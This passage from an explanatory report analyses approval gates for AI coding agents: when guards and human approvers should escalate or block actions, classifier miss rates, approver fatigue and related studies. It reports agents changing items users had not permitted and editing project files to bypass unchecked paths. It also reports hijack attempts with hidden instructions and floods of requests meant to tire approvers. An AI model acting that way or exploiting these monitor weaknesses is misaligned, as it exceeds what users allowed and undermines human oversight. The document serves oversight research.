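|---|---|---|
| No scrutiny | 32.8% | 0% |
| Highest probability of failure | 14.8% | 6.9% |
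| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a running total of risk | 11.8% | 4.3% |
| Highest probability × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Highest consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% |

Every rule that considered consequences led to fewer harmful runs than ranking actions by probability of failure alone. CASEL did not prevent more harmful runs than ranking actions by probability times consequence, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals. Most of CASEL's gain came from matching the response to how reversible the action was. When verification was the only safeguard available, 15.5% of runs were harmful with the same amount of compute.

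The running total was meant to stop many small risks from adding up. It added the estimated expected harm of every action that ran directly, and the system had to choose a stronger response once the next action would take the total over a fixed budget. This made results worse for the same effort, because a full budget forced the system to spend effort on low-risk actions late in a run. In general, when losses simply add up, the harm already risked cannot change which response is best for the next action.

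Zhang and colleagues prove that the budget caps the expected harm from actions run directly if the amount counted against the budget for each action is at least its true risk. Well-calibrated estimates are right on average, so they are often too low for individual actions. In the simulation, they were too low for 54% of the actions run directly.

The simulation assumed a 4% miss rate for approval, far below the 24% to 86% found in experiments with people. Halving the effectiveness of every safeguard raised CASEL's share of harmful runs from 7.0% to 21.0%. The simulation had no false rejects and never used abstention, its equivalent of blocking. Its ranking of the rules is more informative than its absolute rates, because the rates depend on how well the safeguards work, which nobody measured.

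### Does a reviewer check more when the risk is higher?

The rule helps only if its assumption about how a reviewer responds to risk is correct. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI system. Each brief contained nine figures for three companies, and the experimenter had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up any line in the companies' official filings.

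Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes and caught any planted error, while skipping the check risked losing 600 minutes. A full check saves time on average when the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. This is Lonkar's condition with k = 27, L = 600 and m = 0.

In 120 reviews, Lijo told the model the drafter's true error rate. At 2%, the model made no lookups in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, where a full check and no check were about equally good, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked every line. The model switched from no check to a full check close to the break-even rate, but it rarely checked only some of the lines: in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. Partial checks would have been slightly better at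 low error rates, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave the reviewing model instructions with a false error rate of 3%, just below break-even. The true rate was 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures reached the client. Based on the minutes the instructions assigned to checking and to losses, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of losses.

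Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the harm came entirely from skipped checks. An operator may therefore change a reviewer's effective m by telling it that an agent is reliable, even if the reviewer's ability stays the same.

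The experiment used one model as the reviewer and stated the costs, so it shows that this model could follow the arithmetic, but not that people would. Anthropic's testers received neither costs nor error rates, and an approver who sees only a command has to guess both.

### When p or L is wrong

Errors in p matter more for a weak approver. For m = 86%, the band's upper limit is only about 1.5 times its lower limit. If the guard's estimate of p is off by that factor in either direction, every action that belongs in the band falls outside it. For the strong approver, the upper limit is about 80 times the lower one, so moderate errors often leave the decision unchanged.

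Underestimating risk is usually worse than overestimating it, because an overestimate can lose at most B on one action, while an underestimate can lose up to L. Suppose the approver has m = 10% and the guard's estimate is a tenth of the true risk. The guard then estimates a 10% risk as 1% and escalates the action, for an expected loss of 102 instead of the 18 from blocking. If the guard's estimate is instead ten times the true risk, it blocks an action with a true risk of 1%, for an expected loss of 19.8 instead of the 12 from escalating.

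Lijo finds a similar imbalance in a model of how long a person should check a draft. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a person who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses the equivalent of 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7. The first figure assumes that the underestimate is still high enough to make checking seem worthwhile.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In CASEL's simulation, skipping the step that calibrated the failure estimates raised the share of harmful runs from 7.0% to 8.2%. Halving the estimates raised it to 16.6%.

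Calibration is hardest at the low harm rates where it matters most for the rule. To be 95% confident that a kind of action is harmful less than 0.022% of the time, the lower limit for the strong approver, an auditor would need about 13,500 independent examples, all harmless. Lonkar derives the general formula for the number of examples, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p, where p is the harm rate to be ruled out. Multiple actions from the same project or user count for less because they are not independent.

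If the operator is unsure of L, the rule should use its average, because all three expected losses are linear in L. But rare disasters can dominate that average. If 99% of harmful deletions cause a loss of 1,000 and 1% cause a loss of 1,000,000, the average is nearly 11,000, so an operator who uses the typical loss would run actions that are about eleven times too risky. As with the approver's criterion, an error in L has nearly the same effect as an equal error in p.

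Payments are easier because the amount gives a rough value for L. If p = 0.1% and the other costs in the worked example are in dollars, the strong approver should see payments above about $2,200. The weak approver should see only payments between about $14,300 and $20,900, and the guard should block anything larger. In practice, B would probably rise with the amount too, which would raise the upper limit.

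Some methods don't require the operator to assign a numerical weight to each kind of error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a method in which the operator sets the highest acceptable risk among automatic decisions, then automates as many decisions as that limit allows. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how often the system may leave a case undecided. For an approval gate, such limits could come from a safety target or from the number of prompts a person can read.

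LookOut let its users set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that thresholds chosen this way still imply values for the outcomes, and an operator can work backwards to find them. If a guard runs every action with a risk below 1%, and m, f, B and k are as in the strong approver's case, that threshold is right only if L is about 221. An operator who thinks a deleted database is worse than eleven needless refusals has set the threshold too high.

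## What changes when an automated guard screens actions first?

The escalation band assumed a guard that can put a number on each action's risk. Many guards give a cruder answer: they flag an action or they don't, and sometimes they are wrong. Such a guard can share the work with an approver in three ways:

- The guard blocks everything it flags, and nobody is asked.
- The guard sends flagged actions to the approver and lets the rest run.
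- The guard blocks what it flags and sends the approver everything else, so either of them can stop an action.

### The error rates of each arrangement

Let m_g be the share of harmful actions that the guard fails to flag, and f_g the share of safe actions that it flags. The approver's rates are m and f, as before.

| Arrangement | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks alone | m_g | f_g |
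| Approver decides on flagged actions only | m_g + (1 − m_g)·m | f_g·f |
| Either can block | m_g·m | f_g + (1 − f_g)·f |

When the approver decides only on flagged actions, a harmful action runs if the guard misses it, or if the guard flags it and the approver approves it. When either the guard or the approver can block an action, a harmful action runs only if both miss it. The formulas are exact if m and f are the approver's values for the actions that reach the approver. If the guard and the approver make errors independently, the approver's ordinary m and f can be used.

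Suppose the guard flags 90% of harmful actions and 10% of safe ones, and the rest of the running example stays the same (1,000 actions, q = 0.5%, m = 20%, f = 5%).

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run | Chance of at least one | Safe actions refused | Requests to the approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | 1.0 | 63% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Guard blocks alone | 0.5 | 39% | 100 | 0 |
| Approver decides on flagged actions only | 1.4 | 75% | 5 | 104 |
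| Either can block | 0.1 | 10% | 144 | 896 |

Asking a person about the flagged actions cuts needless refusals from 100 to 5, but it nearly triples the number of harmful actions that run. The approver can only release actions that the guard would have blocked, so this arrangement always lets through at least as much harm as the guard alone. It also lets through at least as much harm as an approver who reads everything. Ignoring the effort of reviewing, asking a person is better than automatic blocking here only if a harmful action is less than about 105 times as bad as a needless refusal.

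Anthropic's classifier has the same structure, with a second model pass in place of the approver. By Anthropic's figures, a fast first stage flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. A slower second stage then reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of the safe ones, which cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. At q = 0.5%, the second stage would let through about 81 more safe actions and about 0.5 more harmful ones per 1,000 screened. It is therefore worth adding if a harmful action is less than about 155 times as bad as a needless block. This threshold is rough because the miss rates are based on only 52 real actions.

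### What the approver sees after screening

Screening changes the mix of requests as well as their number. Without a guard, one request in 200 is harmful. In the example, the guard flags 4.5 harmful actions and 99.5 safe ones, so about 4.3% of flagged actions are harmful. About 0.06% of unflagged actions, or one in 1,800, are harmful.

Even if 4.3% of a guard's flags are correct, it raises 22 false alarms for every real one. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that often only a small proportion of an automated detector's warnings are true, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. This happens because the events being detected are rare. If 0.5% of actions are harmful (q = 0.5%), a guard that catches 90% of them can flag no more than about 0.45% of safe actions if half of its flags are to be correct.

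An approver should use a different criterion for each group, because the best criterion depends on the base rate of harmful actions. If 0.4 was right for unscreened actions, the criterion should fall to about −0.5 for flagged ones. This lowers m from 20% to 4% and raises f from 5% to 22%. Reviewing only the flagged actions then lets 0.7 harmful actions run instead of 1.4, and refuses 22 safe ones instead of 5.

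For unflagged actions, the criterion should rise to about 1.3, where the approver misses 52% of the few harmful actions left. An operator who measures m before installing a guard therefore can't assume m will stay the same afterwards. People tend to adjust their criterion too little, so the real rates probably lie between the unadjusted and adjusted ones.

### Setting the guard for the pair

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives an automated monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that a different threshold works better for the monitor and the person together. They modelled the two as noisy channels with partly correlated information, in settings such as cockpits and power-plant control rooms. Overall performance depended heavily on how the monitor's threshold interacted with the person's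 strategy, and they concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold with the person's workload in mind.

A calculation with the guard and approver above shows how this can happen. Suppose a harmful action is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal (L = 50B) and each review adds a loss of B/20. The table gives the losses over 1,000 actions, with the approver's m and f held at 20% and 5%.

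| | Harmful actions the guard misses | Safe actions the guard flags | Requests to the approver | Total loss, in units of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | – | – | 1,000 | 150 |
| Guard alone, at its own best threshold | 23% | 3.4% | 0 | 91 |
| Approver decides on flagged actions, same threshold | 23% | 3.4% | 38 | 99 |
| Approver decides on flagged actions, lower threshold | 3.4% | 23% | 234 | 80 |

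If the guard uses the threshold that works best on its own, adding a human approver makes results worse, because the approver releases some of the harmful actions the guard flagged and has few false alarms to correct. With a lower threshold, the guard catches nearly everything harmful and the approver clears the false alarms, so the two together do better than either alone.

The weak point of this calculation is that it holds m fixed. An approver who gets six times as many flags, nearly all of them false, may start to approve them without checking. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe it as a loss of compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds. Its counterpart is reliance, the tendency to relax when the alarm is silent, which falls when the guard misses actions it should flag.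 The paper also reports that in Sorkin and Woods's analysis, a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate is relatively low.

Their own experiments gave more support to a low threshold. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target, to simulate flying, while an alert warned of aircraft on a collision course. At a neutral threshold, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. At a lower threshold, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked the target better. However, more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, and 42 of the second alert's 58 alarms were true. An approver who finds one real threat in 23 flags has much more reason to stop checking them than these pilots did.

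### The most that a pair can achieve

Another option is to show the approver every action together with the guard's verdict and leave the decision to the approver. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result of this arrangement. They assumed that the guard gives only a yes or no, that the person weighs it perfectly, and that the guard's information is independent of the person's. If the person has sensitivity d′_H and the guard d′_A, the best combined sensitivity is approximately

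√(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3·d′_H·d′_A).

The formula is a curve fitted to the computed values, not a theorem. If the guard gave the person its full score instead of a yes or no, and the person used it perfectly, the last term would disappear.

| Person's d′ | Guard's d′ | Best pair, computed | Best pair, by the formula | Best pair with the guard's full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
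| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

Pairing a person with the guard helps most when the two are about equally good, and even then the gain is modest. A person with half the guard's sensitivity adds only 0.06 to the guard's sensitivity. The formula fails when one member is less than about a third as sensitive as the other, because it then predicts that the pair will do worse than its better member, which can't happen if the person weighs the guard's verdict perfectly.

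In the running example, the guard's d′ is about 2.6 and the approver's is about 2.5, so the formula gives a combined d′ of 3.3. An approver who used the flags perfectly would miss about 9% of harmful actions and refuse about 3% of safe ones, compared with 20% and 5% without the guard. They would still have to read all 1,000 requests.

To get this benefit, the approver has to use a lower cutoff for flagged actions than for unflagged ones. The best gap between the two cutoffs, measured as a difference in ln β, depends only on the guard's accuracy. Here it is ln(9 × 9), or about 4.4, which for this approver means moving the cutoff by 1.8 standard deviations. Meyer and Kuchar define trust as the gap a person actually uses divided by the best gap. When trust is zero, the person ignores the guard, and the pair performs like the person alone. When trust is very high, the person obeys the guard,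 and the pair performs like the guard alone.

Trusting the guard completely or ignoring it does no harm if the person ends up relying on whichever of them, person or guard, is better. But a person who trusts a weak guard too much does worse than they would have done alone, and one who trusts a strong guard too little makes the pair perform worse than the guard alone. When the guard is much more or much less sensitive than the person, only a narrow range of trust helps, and small deviations from it reduce performance by more than the best level of trust could add. Misplaced trust does little harm when the two have similar sensitivities.

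### How well people use such aids

People mostly underuse good aids. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, participants responded too little to a valid warning and did worse than the warning system would have done alone. When a warning was worthless, they still responded to it and did worse than they would have without it.

Later researchers measured the shortfall by comparing people with statistical models of teamwork that range from perfect weighting to very inefficient strategies. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used seven such models to explain why people with a 93% reliable aid fell short of the ideal. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, the aid had a d′ of 3 and also displayed its level of certainty, but the human-aid teams still performed close to the least efficient models and far less efficiently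 than pairs of people. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found the same when people judged faces with an aid, and *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found that people also used aids suboptimally in simulated security screening.

People who use an automated aid inefficiently can still do better than they would without it. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's discrimination, while one that was right 60% of the time did not. An approval gate faces a harder test, which is whether the person and the guard together do better than the guard alone, because an operator with a 96% reliable guard could also let it decide without a person.

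### The classifier and the testers together

Anthropic's trial with planted dangerous commands allows a direct check on a real guard, because testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Together with the total number each blocked, these figures determine how many commands both blocked and how many both allowed.

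| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The three arrangements would have stopped very different shares of these commands:

- The classifier alone blocks 89.0%.
- If either can block, the share rises to 89.6%.
- If a command stops only when both object, as when the approver decides on flagged actions, the share is 13.0%.

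The extra 0.6 points stop few harmful actions for the review work and needless refusals they require. If q = 0.5% and testers refuse about 3% of safe prompts (the rough figure from ordinary use), someone would have to read about 35,000 prompts for each additional harmful action stopped, and the operator would have to accept about a thousand needless refusals.

The errors overlap too. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the 1,053 cases were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Some commands were presumably harder for both to detect. On THERP's scale from 0 to 1, the dependence is about 0.6, but that estimate rests on only six catches, and anything from 0.2 to 0.8 would fit. The overlap makes little practical difference here. With independent errors, the classifier and testers together would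 have stopped 90.5% of the commands.

The 13.0% is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for a product that asks people about flagged actions. The testers saw an ordinary prompt and did not know that a classifier had flagged the action. A warning might have made them look harder. Meyer and Kuchar describe an earlier experiment in which people seemed to become more sensitive, not just more suspicious, when an alert was present. Flagged prompts would also be rare enough to stand out. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions include a block at one company that uses the classifier. If approvers of flagged commands missed 24% of the dangerous ones, the same miss rate as volunteers who saw the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the arrangement would stop about 68% of all dangerous commands. It could stop at most 89%, the share that the classifier flags.

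Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks raises a similar doubt. If people respond as the testers did, the weaker check takes over just when the agent has repeatedly tried something the classifier flagged as dangerous. People may well be more alert after a run of blocks, but the trial didn't test that.

### Tests in which the classifier did poorly

The classifier's 89% depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. Anthropic also arranged two outside evaluations, and both gave good results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded against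 Anthropic's latest models with the classifier off, so this evaluation is stronger evidence of the agents' own resistance than of the guard's effectiveness.

The classifier did far worse in the first independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests are deliberately vague about which items the user means. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers one job but not similar ones. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an item the user hadn't permitted it to change. The system allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 20% of the permitted actions.

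Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check, because users can review and undo the edits later. In the test, the lists of jobs and stored files were project files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the list directly. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented these edits, which account for 51 of the 115 misses.

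Among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of the forbidden ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. It therefore blocked both kinds at nearly the same rate (30% and 32%), so its d′ was about zero. When the request concerned production systems, false blocks rose from 9% to 35%, while misses fell only from 88% to 75%. In signal detection terms, the guard's threshold for blocking was lower for these requests, but its sensitivity was no better.

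Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately places permitted and forbidden items side by side. It also used an April 2026 version of Claude Code with an older model. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun on a newer version, in which Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). The equivalent guards in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of forbidden actions. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

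Yang and colleagues also found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions in their runs broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. The researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the 54% because the classifier doesn't always make the same decision about the same action.) So these tests mostly measured the effect of missing instructions, and much less the guard's ability to recognise danger.

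Giving the guard more information did not help unless the rule was also stated. Across ten model settings, showing the guard the results of the agent's earlier commands left misses at about 60%. With the rule stated, the same information cut misses from 9% to 2%. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 permitted actions. The sentences stating the rule came straight from the answer key, so they show the best case. Real users may write incomplete or wrong rules.

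Harm can also hide in code that a harmless-looking command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks for *Shall We Approve?* in which the user asks for something ordinary, such as a deployment, but the project's own tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task was paired with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 72% of the dangerous tasks with no approval and in 63% with Claude Code's approval system. The researchers ran both the agent and the classifier on another company's model, so the 63% reflects the approval system's design more than the product's performance.

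They then replaced the classifier with a guard that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and reports what changed. Harm fell to 7%, and the approving model blocked 2% of the harmless twins. When the same model had to judge from the conversation alone, it blocked 62% of them, because reading the text more suspiciously could not distinguish a harmful command from an identical harmless one.

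An approver who sees only the command shares this blind spot with the guard, so having both would add little. But a user who made a vague request often knows which jobs are theirs and which files they meant. The guard doesn't have this information, and Meyer and Kuchar's formula assumes independent information. None of these three tests included a human approver, so nobody has yet measured how many of the guard's misses (54% or 81%) a user would catch.

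## When does asking for more approvals make the system less safe?

An approver who reads more requests sees more of the harmful actions, but may catch a smaller share of those they see. The escalation band is based on a fixed miss rate, so in it an unnecessary request could waste time but not make any other decision worse. If the miss rate rises with load, an extra request about a harmless action can lead the approver to miss a harmful one later.

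### Coverage multiplied by catch rate

Suppose a guard sends a share e of the agent's actions to the approver and lets the rest run. Let H(e), the coverage, be the share of all harmful actions that the guard sends, and let s be the approver's average catch rate on those harmful actions. The approver then stops a share H(e) × s of all harmful actions, so the system lets the fewest through when H(e) × s is highest.

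Raising e increases H, but it may lower s. The product grows when

(increase in H)/H > (decrease in s)/s

for a small increase in e. Asking more therefore helps only while coverage grows proportionally faster than the catch rate falls. For example, if extra requests raise coverage from 80% to 88%, they do net harm if they also push the catch rate from 50% to below about 45.5%. Only proportions matter, so a poor approver and a good one who lose the same fraction of their catch rate should get the same number of requests.

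The same condition applies to a single action. Let r(ℓ) be the catch rate for the ℓ-th request in a session, and suppose the guard adds a request with action risk p at position ℓ. The approver catches a harmful action there with probability p·r(ℓ). Every later request moves back one place, to a point where the approver is slightly more tired. The extra request reduces total harm only if

p·r(ℓ) > the sum of p_j × [r(j) − r(j + 1)] over all the requests it pushes back,

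where p_j is the risk of the request that was at position j. The left side is what the new request is expected to catch, and the right side is what the approver is expected to miss later because of it. In the escalation band, this later loss, multiplied by L, would be an addition to the review cost k.

If the later requests all have the same risk p̄, most of the terms cancel. With n requests before the addition, the condition becomes

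p/p̄ > 1 − r(n + 1)/r(ℓ).

An action at least as risky as the later ones is therefore always worth asking about, as long as the approver's catch rate is still above zero at the end of the session. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% over the session, as it did among Anthropic's testers, an early action must be at least 71% as risky as the later ones to be worth asking about.

### Why a guard that picks at random should ask about everything

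Now suppose the guard picks n actions at random, and fatigue depends only on the requests the approver has already answered. Every request then has the same probability q of being harmful, and the expected number of catches is

q × [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)].

One more request adds q·r(n + 1) to the approver's total catches, which cannot be negative. The approver therefore catches the most when the guard requests approval for everything, even if fatigue makes later catches rare.

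Under this kind of fatigue, asking for more approvals can make the system less safe only if the guard is better than chance and the approver's accuracy declines steeply enough. The guard has to be better than chance because the added requests must be less risky than the requests they delay. An agent's requests usually arrive in the order of its work, so the approver cannot answer the riskiest ones first. If they could, safe requests added at the end would do no harm.

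The proof no longer holds if fatigue depends on the total workload that the approver expects. Someone who knows that an agent will ask 200 times may skim from the first prompt. Let S(n) be the catch rate throughout a session of n requests. A guard that picks actions at random then gives q·n·S(n) expected catches. An approver who spreads a fixed amount of attention evenly, so that S(n) is proportional to 1/n, would catch as many harmful actions with 50 requests as with 200. If S(n) falls faster than 1/n, asking less often is safer even when the guard cannot tell which actions are harmful.

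### A session of 200 actions

The catch rates of Anthropic's testers give a sense of scale. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, and the approver catches 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The sudden drop at 50 is a simplification, because Anthropic published only the two rates. If harm is equally likely at any point, asking about everything catches

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%)/200 = 8.0%

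of harmful actions. A guard that sends only 20 actions, which together contain 70% of the harm, catches 70% × 17% = 11.9%. It stops about half as much harm again with a tenth of the requests.

With up to 50 requests, the reviewer's catch rate stays at 17%. The guard then catches more harm than full escalation if the actions it escalates account for more than 47% of the harm (8.0/17). Fifty actions chosen at random would account for only 25%.

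The next table compares this guard with a weak one and with random choice. This guard has a d′ of about 1.8, the value needed for the tenth of actions it selects to contain 70% of the harm.

| Requests | Average catch rate (s) | Harm stopped, random choice | Harm stopped, weak guard (d′ = 0.5) | Harm stopped, better guard (d′ = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 1.7% | 3.7% | 11.9% |
| 50 | 17% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 14.8% |
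| 100 | 11% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| 200 | 8% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The better guard should request approval 50 times, using all of the approver's more careful decisions, and then stop. With the weak guard, cutting requests to 100 or 50 prevents slightly less harm than asking about everything, and cutting them to 20 prevents less than half as much. An operator who cuts requests without checking the guard's coverage may therefore allow more harm overall.

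If the testers' decline came from the workload they expected, full escalation might have a catch rate of 5% throughout and stop 5% of the harm, slightly more than the 4.3% from 50 random requests. The random guard would stop more harm with 50 requests than with 200 only if the catch rate in the long session were below about 4.3%.

Every figure in the table is low. If a guard can pick 20 actions that contain 70% of the harm, blocking all 20 would stop that 70%. With q = 0.5%, this would block about 19 safe actions per session, while an approver with f = 3% would refuse fewer than one. Even without counting review time, blocking is better if a harmful action is more than about 32 times as bad as refusing a safe one.

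### Turan's simulation

Turan combined the scores from a working guard with a simulated approver who tires. The guard scored 125 coding-agent actions, of which Turan had labelled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 forbidden. The simulation treats the 83 actions labelled forbidden or in need of approval as dangerous. Most of the 125 were hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package, 23 disguised or adversarial ones, and 12 harmless commands that look alarming. The guard used fixed rules to score the clear cases and a language model to score the others.

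The approver's reliability at load ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The approver catches every dangerous action among the first C requests, where C is the approver's capacity. The catch rate then drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, 40 requests later. Turan tried every threshold for the guard and counted both the dangerous actions the guard let run and those a tired approver would approve.

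| Capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let through 13 to 17 percentage points more dangerous actions than escalating at the best threshold. But when Turan left out fatigue and weighted errors by severity, the same guard did best by escalating almost everything, because it was so poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones in these cases that it could catch the dangerous ones only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

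The reversal follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan states. Nobody fitted the curve's slope, floor or capacity to real people. The simulated approver also catches everything when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in a session. That difference matters less than it seems, because the best number of requests depends on what share of the initial catch rate remains as the approver tires. Turan's approver keeps a fifth of its initial rate at the floor, and the testers kept a little under a third of theirs.

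The order of the actions seems to have contributed to the result. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the curve would give average catch rates of about 39%, 48% and 64% for the three capacities when every action is escalated. The published results imply 31%, 43% and 61%, so the dangerous actions probably came later than average, when the simulated approver was more tired. With an even spread and a capacity of 10, escalating 64% of the actions would be safer than escalating all of them only if that 64% contained at least 79% of the danger.

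The coverage figures also depend on Turan's own labels. The three simulated reviewers had an overall agreement of only κ = 0.52, and their majority verdict matched those labels for 74% of the actions. All the results come from the same 125 actions, so the three rows of the table are not independent confirmations. Turan proposes measuring r(ℓ) in people as the next step.

Someone can also deliberately cause a flood of harmless requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks meant to tire approvers.

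### FALCON's warm-up and decline

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces FALCON, a system that decides whether an AI classifier or a person should label each image in a series. Earlier methods assumed the person's accuracy stayed constant throughout the series.

FALCON's training uses simulated people whose accuracy, w, first improves with practice and then declines. Up to a load of ℓ₁, accuracy rises from its initial level to its peak:

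w = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (ℓ/ℓ₁)².

After that it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a base level:

w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + e^(g(ℓ − ℓ₂))).

The parameter g sets the steepness of the decline, and ℓ₂ is its midpoint. In sessions of 200 everyday images, the simulated people start at 70–90% accuracy and peak at 80–100% after 5 to 20 images. Their accuracy then falls towards 40–50%, with the midpoint of the decline after 50 to 100 images. During the warm-up, an extra case improves the person's accuracy on the next ones, so the later loss in the single-action condition becomes a gain.

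Zhang and colleagues treat the allocation of images as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for a sequence of choices in which each choice affects the next situation. Here, the situation consists of the current image and the number of images the person has already labelled. FALCON earns a reward for each correct label, whether it comes from the person or the AI. It must also keep the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit, and the penalties grow during training whenever the share falls outside these limits. FALCON can therefore learn to save the person for later, harder images.

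The researchers scored each method by its accuracy averaged over every possible division of work, from all human to all AI. FALCON scored 74.0 out of 100 on the everyday images, and the best earlier method scored 71.0. On three other sets of images, FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. When the researchers trained the methods for particular patterns of fatigue, FALCON led by 0.8 points when people barely tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. For people who barely tired, sharing the work was no more accurate than giving all of it to one side.

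These results also come from simulated people. The simulation resets fatigue between sessions but allows no recovery within one, and every image tires the person equally. One test used a real fatigue pattern, in which radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and FALCON again did best.

FALCON differs from an approval gate because the AI labels every image that the person doesn't. Once the person is less accurate than the AI, sending them another image lowers accuracy, even if the system picks images at random. At a gate where unescalated actions run without review, even a tired approver catches some bad actions that would otherwise run. If a guard can also block actions, the situation is closer to FALCON's, and the operator should compare the tired approver's accuracy with the guard's.

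### A small test with people

Yan's experiment with the simulated day of errands directly tested the effect of fewer prompts. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For another group, a language model allowed eight in advance and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Both groups therefore had full coverage, so any difference in harm stopped must come from the catch rate.

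Participants who answered all 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, and those who answered ten blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts did not improve blocking. The groups had only 34 and 44 people, so the difference may be chance. Participants also spent only about two minutes in total on the prompts, which is hardly enough time to tire, so the result is weak evidence about a session with 200 requests.

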